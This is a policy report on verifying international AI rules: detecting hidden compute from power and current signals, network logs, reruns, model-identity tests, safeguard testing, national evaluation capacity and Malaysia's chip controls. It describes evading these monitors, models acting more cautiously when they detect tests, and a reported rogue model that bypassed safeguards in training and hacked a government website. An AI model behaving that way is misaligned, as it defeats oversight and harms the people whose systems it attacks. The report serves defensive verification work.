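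Even if inspectors know exactly how many chips a data centre has, its operator could use them for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss. The energy used by a single operation varies with the number format, the data, the voltage and where in the chip the data sits, all of which the operator controls. An operator who does the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect can use the difference for undeclared work.

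Their first limit comes from energy:

hidden work ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead allowance.

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per operation that inspectors must accept as honest, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The overhead allowance covers uncertainty about cooling, idle chips and the like. An operator can hide more work when there is more declared work, but less when inspectors know more precisely how much energy the declared work should use.

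The second limit is time, since hidden work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free:

hidden work ≤ γ × (1 − h),

where γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format than in the declared one. For an A100 doing declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, γ is 2. If the declared work takes half the time, the hidden work could amount to the machine's whole 16-bit capacity. The lower of the two limits applies.

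Measurements on A100 chips gave an upper limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the declared capacity. This limit is cautious, and real schedules may never reach it, but one schedule that the researchers devised hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 times when the researchers assumed that inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions.

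If the same fractions applied to the 6,000-chip site, the meter alone could miss work equivalent to that of up to about 7,000 chips. Even the most restricted case would leave about 350 chips' worth undetected, enough to run some 22 copies of a model that needs two servers. This combination of methods might rule out a large hidden training run but not a small unauthorised service.

### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

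The pattern of a chip's power use over time contains more information about what the chip is doing than the total does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A program that had learned from labelled examples could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not seen. Its accuracy fell sharply against one kind of disguised training, but a second test restored most of it.

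In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detection method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU while it did only declared work, such as answering questions or waiting. A program then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

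At that rate, a site with a separate sensor on each of 6,000 chips would produce about 680 false alarms an hour. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the chip spent most of those 8.8 hours idle. To use the method, inspectors would probably need a way to combine alarms from many chips.

The reference recording is the monitor's weak point. If it leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which make the mistake obvious. But if the operator manages to include some training in the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and test the monitor with their own training runs. Another limitation is that the monitor was tested with one small model on one chip, whereas a commercial site may run many models under changing loads.

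An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. In the tests, artificial workloads unrelated to AI set off the alarm almost continuously. The host state would need someone to ask the operator for an explanation before making an accusation.

A single power meter for the whole site would be much easier to install. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested usually hid a run from the program when it had only five minutes of readings, but with a day of readings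 it still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

Nobody has yet shown that this works at a real data centre with many chips. The simulation tested whether the meter could detect one dominant training run among smaller jobs, including four small training runs and four that adjusted existing models. It therefore doesn't show that the meter would detect a small retraining job, such as one that removes a restricted model's safeguards.

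### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Network records can show what the chips received and sent. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design, the inspectors keep time-stamped fingerprints of all traffic into and out of the data centre. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the data, and it reveals almost nothing about the content. Later the inspectors choose some fingerprints, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that the declared work accounts for it. If the operator has changed the data, it won't match its fingerprint.

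The gateway can't record results that somebody removes from the site on a drive. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions require new designs for the hardware around the chips. Encrypted traffic is also useless to inspectors unless the operator shares the key.

Inspectors can repeat part of the declared work to check whether it produced the recorded results. For inference, they can rerun a random sample of answers, as in the earlier check for hidden weights. For training, they can start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch and compare the result with the next saved copy. The inspectors pick the samples afterwards, so the operator can't know in advance which parts will be checked. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to fake results that pass a simple rerun.

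Repeating the work requires computers that both the inspectors and the operator trust. Baker and colleagues describe a room in which the inspectors own and run the machines while the operator controls everything that leaves. The operator might let out only a yes or no, which would keep its model weights secret. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and it would be odd for a small state to build it alone.

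The inspectors can then add up the chips' time. The 6,000 chips provide 4.32 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If repeated samples support the operator's claim that declared inference used 4 million, the operator still needs to explain the other 320,000. The chips may have been idle, which power data can help to confirm. This accounting works well when the forbidden activity needs millions of chip-hours, but badly for a restricted model, which can do harm in an afternoon.

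### Building the check into the equipment

Chips could keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues describe a chip that starts only with approved software and signs a certificate recording which model, code and data produced each result. This would give more detail than any outside sensor, but it relies on the same kind of attestation that physical attacks have already broken. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

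Slow cables may be a more practical restriction. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A slow link can carry text answers but not the large exchanges of data that distributed training needs. The company's site would have 47 such groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and the same limits would slow the theft of weights. An operator could still run a restricted model for forbidden customers, or retrain it within a single group.

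### What people can reveal

Employees may know about a violation that no sensor can detect, and inspectors can learn about it from them without new technology. Baker and colleagues propose confidential reporting channels, rewards, and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. Employees could see some of their employer's declarations so that they could recognise a false one. Inspectors can also interview staff separately and look for contradictions.

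Whistleblowing works best when many people have to keep the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A national laboratory with 18 to 26 guards, analysts and operators has few potential whistleblowers, and each would be easy to identify. In a small country, they may also have nowhere else to work. Automation could reduce the number of staff further.

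Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the operator's consent. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones for this intelligence. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to watch the other. That trust is reasonable where the two are rivals, but neither has much reason to report its own companies.

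### Where the main reports disagree

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | Main weakness | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into chips | The operator or supplier may defeat the chip's security | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
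| Network taps | They may see only part of the traffic | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power and other physical sensors, with reruns | Results are imprecise and need trusted computers | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | They depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Usable with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | People may lie successfully | Usable with little preparation |
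| National intelligence | Other states may be unable to check the findings | Already in use for other agreements |

Baker and colleagues leave satellites, cameras and searches for undeclared sites out of the six and treat them as supplements, because a cheat can get round them. Scher and Thiergart give physical inspection a much larger role, and argue that access to buildings can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They think that, with enough political will, states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

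Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about the present. In the Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that all parties had verified.

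The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same technology and will not tolerate inspectors who might learn their secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in. A military laboratory is closer to the first case, and a commercial site that serves power companies is closer to the second. A host state can therefore make verification easier by keeping military work out of the buildings it opens to inspectors.

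The reports also cover sites of different sizes. Baker and colleagues limit their paper to thousands of chips running for months. Harack and colleagues assume that small data centres need checking too, and Scher and Thiergart think they may. A restricted model can run on very few chips, so the conditions in which the RAND layers work best mostly don't apply to it.

Scher and Thiergart also estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most other methods needed years of research. The sensor tests of 2026 are real progress, but they involved only single chips or simulated sites. The three reports are also not fully independent, because Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Scher contributed to the Oxford one.

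All three are designed for a government that cheats with the help of its companies. A host state that only wants to check a foreign operator has an easier task, because it may be willing to trust the chip maker's signed records and its own police can keep the operator from tampering with the machines. The government that licensed the model can't rely on those police if it suspects the host state.

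### Who needs the skill

A host state doesn't need experts in every method. The table assumes a shared technical body that several states pay for, and a richer partner with satellites and intelligence agencies.

| Method | Who needs the specialist skill | What the host state contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Rich partner, or a common body that buys images | Local knowledge of suspicious buildings |
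| Chip register and sales records | Common body, with help from chip-making states | Customs records and a list of owners |
| Location checks | Chip makers and common body | A secure place for a timing server |
| Electricity data | Host state; modest skill is enough | A duty on the grid company to share records |
| Site visits | Common body, accompanied by host officials | Right of entry at short notice |
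| Power sensors | Common body or rich partner | Permission to install them, and protection from tampering |
| Network records and reruns | Common body with trusted computers | A duty on operators to keep and produce records |
| Functions built into chips | Chip makers and rich partner | Import or licence conditions that require them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Common body or host state | Protection from dismissal and prosecution |
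| Intelligence | Rich partner | Tips from its own police |

A shared inspection body makes sense because specialists are scarce. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers. Not everyone in the field was there, but a ministry would struggle to hire even one of those who were. A shared team could visit several countries with the same instruments.

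A rich partner has better intelligence but also its own interests. Baker and colleagues think operators may trust a neutral third party more, although it would take time to set up and would lack spies and satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

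The smallest useful contribution from a host state is a legal right of entry, customs records, electricity data and a register of large chip owners. This needs only a small office. If three officials visit each of ten sites twice a year, and each visit takes five days with preparation and a report, the work comes to

10 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 300 working days,

or about one and a half full-time posts. With two more people to keep the register and compare it with the customs and electricity records, an office of four could manage. Its staff would need to count servers and notice discrepancies, but they would not need to know how to analyse a chip's current.

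The host state can't delegate the legal authority this work requires. A foreign inspector can't force a landlord to open a door, make the grid company disclose a customer's bills, or promise an employee that the local courts won't punish her for talking. The state also has to supply honest records. If its customs officers take bribes to leave chips out of those records, even a well-equipped common body will start from false numbers.

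It also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then, if necessary, opening a focused investigation or imposing a temporary pause or a limited penalty. They add that other states may reasonably expect the host government to notice a violation on its territory before outsiders do, and may suspect it of complicity if it stays silent. The common body can send its analysis of an unusual power reading, but a local official has to be able to order the operator to preserve its records and let the inspectors in.

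## How can a state check that a model follows its safety rules?

Chip counts and power readings can support an operator's claim that its data centre only answers requests. They can't show which model gives the answers or who receives them. Suppose that the company with the 10-megawatt site may host a restricted model there on five conditions:

1. Only the approved version of the model runs.
2. Its safeguards stay on.
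3. Only approved users can reach it.
4. The operator keeps a record of every request and answer.
5. The operator reports serious incidents to the host state.

A small office can gather some evidence on each condition without a laboratory. But an operator that wants to cheat can often pass a check by behaving well when it expects one.

### Which version is running

The easiest evidence to collect is a fingerprint of the weights file, the same kind of short number that inspectors can use for network traffic. The developer gives the state the fingerprint of the approved file, and an official watches the operator compute one from the file on its servers. A match proves that the right file is on the disk, but the operator could load a different file after the official leaves. Honest operators can also fail the check, because compressing a model to save memory changes the file. The licence should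 therefore list a fingerprint for every version it allows.

Attestation reduces the first problem, because the chip signs a statement about what it has loaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider it the most robust defence against an operator who swaps models in software. They ran a small Llama model from Meta on one GPU with and without this protection. The protection cut throughput by 3% when 64 requests arrived together, close to NVIDIA's claim of 2%, but by 15% for a single request. A ministry with few users would therefore notice the slowdown more than a busy commercial service. Attestation also fails against an operator who can forge the chip's signature, as the physical attacks of 2025 allow.

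Without attestation, the state has to judge the model by its answers. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with open models.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It usually named its family but rarely gave its size correctly, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity made the test much less reliable |
| Train a program to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy in telling a model from its compressed copy, no better than guessing |
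| Compare scores on a standard exam | 78.2% for a large Llama model, 77.8% for its compressed copy |
| Compare the statistical pattern of many answers | No better than chance when the operator sent a fifth of requests to the substitute |

An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The state therefore has to write its own questions, keep them secret, and send them from accounts that look like any other customer's.

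A stronger test compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens with those from a trusted copy. A host state will rarely have a trusted copy, and operators can decline to release the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic's service released none. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service shows its customers, because many other methods need access that customers don't get.

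Some services probably crudely substitute one model for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, including in places where the developers don't sell access. Of the 24 models they checked, 11 failed an identity test and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

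A licensed company has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a licensed company would cheat. But the state has to repeat its tests at irregular times, because either could switch models after passing one.

### Whether the safeguards are on

For a safety rule, a copy of the approved model retrained to stop refusing matters more than a compressed copy. The state can check for a retrained copy directly by sending requests that the model should refuse.

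A state should run its tests through the finished service, because the weights contain only some of the safeguards. The operator adds others around the model, such as filters, login checks and standing instructions, and the fingerprint of the weights file doesn't cover them. Tests of the model alone miss these parts but remain the most common kind, according to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 study by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

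The sampling formula for missing servers also works here. If the safeguards fail on 1% of forbidden requests, an office that sends 300 of them has only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the model refuses all 300, the office can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1% for requests like those. To show that it is below 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 requests. Even a 1% failure rate isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

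A model may also detect that it is being tested, because some of the text it learned from is about safety testing. It may then answer more cautiously than it does in ordinary use, and the pass rate would overstate how safe the service is. An office can't correct for this without knowing how often the model detects a test.

The state's testing office can make its test requests harder to detect by copying the style and length of real ones. It can also compare the test results with a random sample from the operator's records. If the model refuses nearly every forbidden request from the office but the records show it answering similar ones from customers, the office should distrust the test. This comparison works only if the operator keeps honest records, and it won't reveal how the model would respond to a dangerous request that no customer has made yet.

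Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also wrote that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

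### Whether tests in English are enough

An operator's model could pass 300 tests in English and still help criminals who write in Malay. In 2025, government agencies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and several other places jointly tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The tests covered privacy breaches, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts. According to Dias, the agencies concluded that safeguards were weaker outside English and that machine translation of the data was not good enough.

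Dias gives no failure rates for the exercise, so a ministry can't tell from the study how large the gap is in its own language, but it could measure the gap itself. If the safeguards failed on 1% of requests in English and 5% in Kiswahili, for example, 300 requests in each language would produce about 3 failures in English and 15 in Kiswahili, which is probably enough to notice the difference. Checking 300 answers in each of ten languages at five minutes an answer would take 250 hours, or less than seven weeks for one person, though several people would probably have to share the work because one person is unlikely to speak all ten languages.

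Writing good questions takes longer. Indian evaluators adapting an American set of questions about bias checked every question template by hand, added and removed some, and had people verify the translations into seven languages. The original set covered race, religion and disability but not caste. The group Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write about 1,000 test requests on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

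The licence for a model that finds software flaws is unlikely to mention caste bias, but the same approach would work for requests about cyberattacks. The results would matter outside India because an attacker in any country can use a free translation tool to put a request into whichever language the safeguards handle worst. A state with few engineers may therefore be able to supply what a well-funded foreign institute lacks, namely people who know how its citizens would phrase a forbidden request.

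### Users, records and incident reports

To check the rule on users, an official can compare the operator's list of accounts with the list of approved people. But the lists may match even when unapproved people are using the model through an approved person's account. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied sell access with their own credentials, so the developer's records would show one customer where there might be hundreds. Reselling isn't technically difficult, since 11 of the 17 services they identified ran on open-source software that can manage keys and pass on requests. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity.

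The office can look for accounts that are busy at all hours or send requests on unrelated subjects. It can also buy access from a reseller who claims to offer the restricted model. Since nearly half of the models in the audit failed the identity test, the reseller's claim alone is weak evidence of a breach. The office could send an unusual but harmless sentence through the reseller and then search the operator's records for it. If the sentence appears, the entry also identifies the account the reseller is using.

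The search works only if the records are complete. An operator can make them hard to rewrite unnoticed by adding a fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one and sending the latest fingerprint to the state every evening. If anyone then edits or deletes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The state doesn't need to store or read any conversations.

However, the operator can leave a request out of the log from the start. Officials can test for this by sending requests through ordinary-looking accounts and later asking to see the log entries. As with missing servers, 60 such tests would probably expose an operator that drops 5% of requests at random. Officials will find nothing if the operator leaves out only the requests of one favoured customer.

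A state may also have no legal way to get the records. Many of the largest operators are American, and US law restricts what they can give to foreign authorities. Dias explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops companies from handing over personal communications, even anonymised ones, unless the requesting state has a legal assistance treaty with the US or an agreement under the US CLOUD Act. A host state needs to settle this before it issues the licence, because otherwise it may have a right of inspection that the operator can't lawfully honour.

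Incident reports are the weakest evidence of the five. If an operator reports nothing for a year, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or hidden them. A deadline helps show when an operator is late. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, says a British bill will bring data centres under cybersecurity rules, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and introduce tougher fines. A licence for a restricted model would need to define incidents more widely, because the model could help a customer commit an attack even if nobody attacked the operator.

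The harm may also occur in a country that has no contract with the operator. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that a rogue OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A host state should therefore compare an operator's reports with complaints from abroad and the findings of its own incident team. It could also agree to hold unannounced drills, in which a tester triggers a fake incident and the office times how long the operator takes to report it.

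### What an independent evaluation takes

These checks show whether an operator follows the rules for a model that has already been evaluated. An independent evaluation is much more demanding, and tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist a skilled attacker.

Evaluators first need access to the model. Ideally, they can test it both as customers would use it and with the filters switched off, to see what it could do if the filters failed. Even Britain has no guaranteed access, because its institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The same paper cites a September report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. That month it wrote that no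 organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The evaluators also need test questions that the developer hasn't seen, and specialists who can judge the answers. A cyber specialist has to build a realistic network for the model to attack, then work out whether the attack would succeed elsewhere. A biologist has to tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon or only sounds expert. The evaluators need premises where they can keep the questions and the dangerous answers secret, and isolate the model well enough to prevent another attack like the one on the Australian website.

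The computing cost of testing depends on who runs the model. A state that tests a model through the developer's service pays for tokens. Dias cites HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, which cost $38,001 in fees for closed models and took about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. It used 12.2 billion tokens across 30 models, or about 406 million each. At the April 2026 price of Mythos Preview, the input alone would cost about $10,000 for that many tokens.

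To run a medium to large model on its own machines, a state needs at least four to eight GPUs, and perhaps dozens for the largest models. Renting GPUs from Google's cloud service costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their performance.

Tests for dangerous abilities can cost far more than HELM, which measures qualities such as accuracy and bias. In July 2026, Britain's institute warned that cheaper tests may underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a small state spends $10,000 on tests and finds no dangerous abilities, it may have stopped too early to detect them.

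Free software reduces the work of testing a model. Britain's Inspect, Singapore's Project Moonshot and Anthropic's Petri automate steps such as sending questions to a model and scoring its answers. Several national institutes already use Inspect. An office that adopts it doesn't have to write this code, a task Dias describes as extremely time-consuming, but still needs somebody with basic programming skills to run it. The office also needs a biologist, computing power, secret questions in the local language and access to the restricted model, none of which the software provides.

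### What governments spend

Dias compares the budgets of the main government institutes with the first sums that India and Brazil set aside for AI trust and safety. Mint's *AI oversight* gives different figures for two of these amounts.

| Country or body | Dias | Mint |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $82 million | $10 million a year |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | about £66 million a year |
| European Union | $51 million | – |
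| Canada | $36.5 million | – |
| Brazil | about $7 million | – |
| India | about $2 million | – |

The two American figures differ eightfold, probably because they count different things. The British figures are nearly the same number in different currencies, so one source may give the wrong currency. Whichever figures are right, the gap between rich and poor countries is large and growing. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, more than 60 times India's initial allocation.

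The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, recruited from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its £66 million budget comes to at most £660,000 for each of them. Even a well-paid engineer costs much less than that, so a large part of the budget probably goes on computing, research grants and other staff. At the $50,000 salary assumed earlier for a secure facility, India's $2 million would pay 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computers. An office that spent half of the money on testing could employ 20 people.

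### Gaps in skills and law

For the Partnership on AI study, Dias combined published research with advice from a working group and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The interviewees came from civil society, universities and firms that do "assurance", which means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Their accounts describe the problems but don't show how common they are. The study also covers AI in general, from hiring software to chatbots, so its findings apply only partly to restricted models.

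The study found that training in subjects such as machine learning and statistics is often too expensive, courses are scarce, and many skilled people leave for better pay abroad. Certification bodies often lack the staff to handle AI. The skilled people who stay are largely absent from international discussions. Kenya is the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although India and China have similar bodies.

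Most developing countries have no AI law that requires testing. One interviewee said that the firms that test their models are mainly those with international clients, which have to meet foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Privacy laws can make testing harder. Data laws in Kenya and neighbouring countries ruled out simply anonymising data, so AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use costly methods that leave the data on local devices.

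Governments may also fear retaliation. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find such threats harder to resist. With a restricted model, the threats may come from the same government that licenses it.

Dias proposes that states choose what to check through a national risk assessment, select suitable methods, build skills and computing with outside funding, set rules or standards, and cooperate with other countries. For a restricted model, the licence already settles much of what to check, so cooperation is likely to help most. Dias also suggests starting with an organisation's procedures where technical testing is too difficult. An office can read an operator's policy on checking users more easily than it can test a model. But a good policy doesn't stop an approved user from selling a login, so the office would still need to look at the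 records.

### Accepting another state's evaluation

A state without its own evaluators checks very little if it only reads the developer's test report. The developer knows the model better than anyone and may be completely honest, but it chose the tests, ran them, and makes money if the state approves the model. Repeating 100 of the tests, picked at random, could expose invented results, though it would not reveal a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for.

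Another government's evaluation is better evidence, and it may be getting easier to obtain. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. Britain is not home to any major AI developer, so it has less reason to favour one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But it tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, which gives it some reason not to anger them. Its access also depends on the US government, as the 17 days showed. Britain's AI minister conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

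The strongest argument for accepting a foreign evaluation is that a model's weights are the same everywhere. If British specialists find that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, it can do so in Zambia too, and Zambian officials gain little by repeating the work. Findings about a deployed service apply less well abroad, because the filters, users, records and languages may differ. A host state could therefore accept the foreign evaluation of what the model can do and focus its own checks on how the local operator runs it.

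The evaluation has to include the fingerprint of the file that the specialists tested, so that the host state can confirm that its operator has the same file. It should also give the date, the languages, the amount of computing used, and whether the filters were on. Without these details, a ministry might rely on a test of an earlier version, done in English with little computing.

Baker and colleagues warn that, whoever the evaluator is, states may be able to verify that a model scored below some limit on a test, but they need a separate analysis to show that a low score means a low risk. If thirty states accept one institute's evaluation, any mistake in it affects them all. Ten other countries have set up institutes like Britain's, so a cautious host state could ask for a second opinion on the most dangerous models. It should also have a written promise that the evaluators will report any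 new danger quickly, because a later test may find one while the model is already running on its territory.

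## What has Malaysia's attempt to monitor its data centres shown?

By November 2026 the Malaysian government had approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which were operating, but it had no list of the companies importing AI chips for them. It is now trying to compile one under pressure from the United States, which suspects that Chinese companies use Malaysia to get around American limits on chip sales.

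Most of the growth has been in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Johor had almost no data centre capacity in 2020 and about 80% of the country's total by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research office. AMRO attributes the growth to cheap electricity, plentiful water, and Malaysia's appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese investors. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion).

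Nobody seems to know how much of this capacity serves China. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts does, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), also in The Straits Times, cites industry and government sources who say that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, leases about 90% of the capacity in Johor. Both estimates can be right only if Johor's share of the national total has fallen below 56%. Capacity is also a poor measure of AI work. A source familiar with DayOne, a large Singapore-based operator, said TikTok used DayOne's buildings for ordinary processors.

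### A permit to leave, but none to enter

Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a permit from the trade ministry. Importing them requires no permit. These details come from a ministry statement of 13 November 2026, reported in the Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Some later reports wrongly date the permit rule to July 2026, but Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* had already described it in 2025.

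Asia Financial noted that the permit rule left Chinese data centres free to import American chips for use inside Malaysia. This was government policy at the time. According to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026), the ministry had said in June 2025 that AI servers were not controlled items and that data centres could make their own leasing decisions.

A check on chip exports works badly without a record of imports, and Malaysia had only the number of chips exported with permits. Smugglers don't apply for permits, so customs officers have to notice that chips are missing. To do that, they need to subtract the number exported with permits from the number imported and compare the result with a count at the site.

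### Where the American rule draws the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the US rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule has two main parts for a host state.

One part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. An operator that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if the chips never move.

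Data centres that were already serving these companies had 90 days to get a licence, and applying by the deadline of 17 February 2027 is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, so some of ByteDance's work may fall outside it.

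The other part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

TPP measures the speed of chips, so the 12 million limit can be turned into a number of machines. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 a TPP of 15,832:

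12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

With Nvidia's newer B300, rated at 54,000, only 223 chips pass the limit.

How much computing is that? At 16 bits an operation, an H100 can do 15,832 / 16 = 989.5 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training because they spend time waiting for data. If 760 of them average 40% of it for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform

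760 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At that rate they would need ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A customer would therefore exceed the new limit long before it had rented enough chips to train one of the largest models, but it could run one while staying well below the limit. The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples fits on 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips for 47 copies without triggering the licence requirement.

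The limit also makes the host state's search harder. Under the earlier assumptions about server power and cooling, 95 servers draw about 1.3 megawatts. More than half of Johor's data centres are built for over 100 megawatts, so a tenant could exceed the limit using little more than 1% of such a site's power. Malaysia already knows where its large data centres are, but now has to find out who their customers are.

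### The allegations about Speedmatrix

Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore cloud computing company called Megaspeed, rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings its own servers. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*, in The Business Times, reports that The New York Times used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The US bars the export of this technology to China.

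One suspicion is that some of these chips left Malaysia for China. The other is that they stayed in Johor while a Chinese company used them over the internet. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a site belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It also reports that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment as collateral. The loan shows a business connection but not who used the servers.

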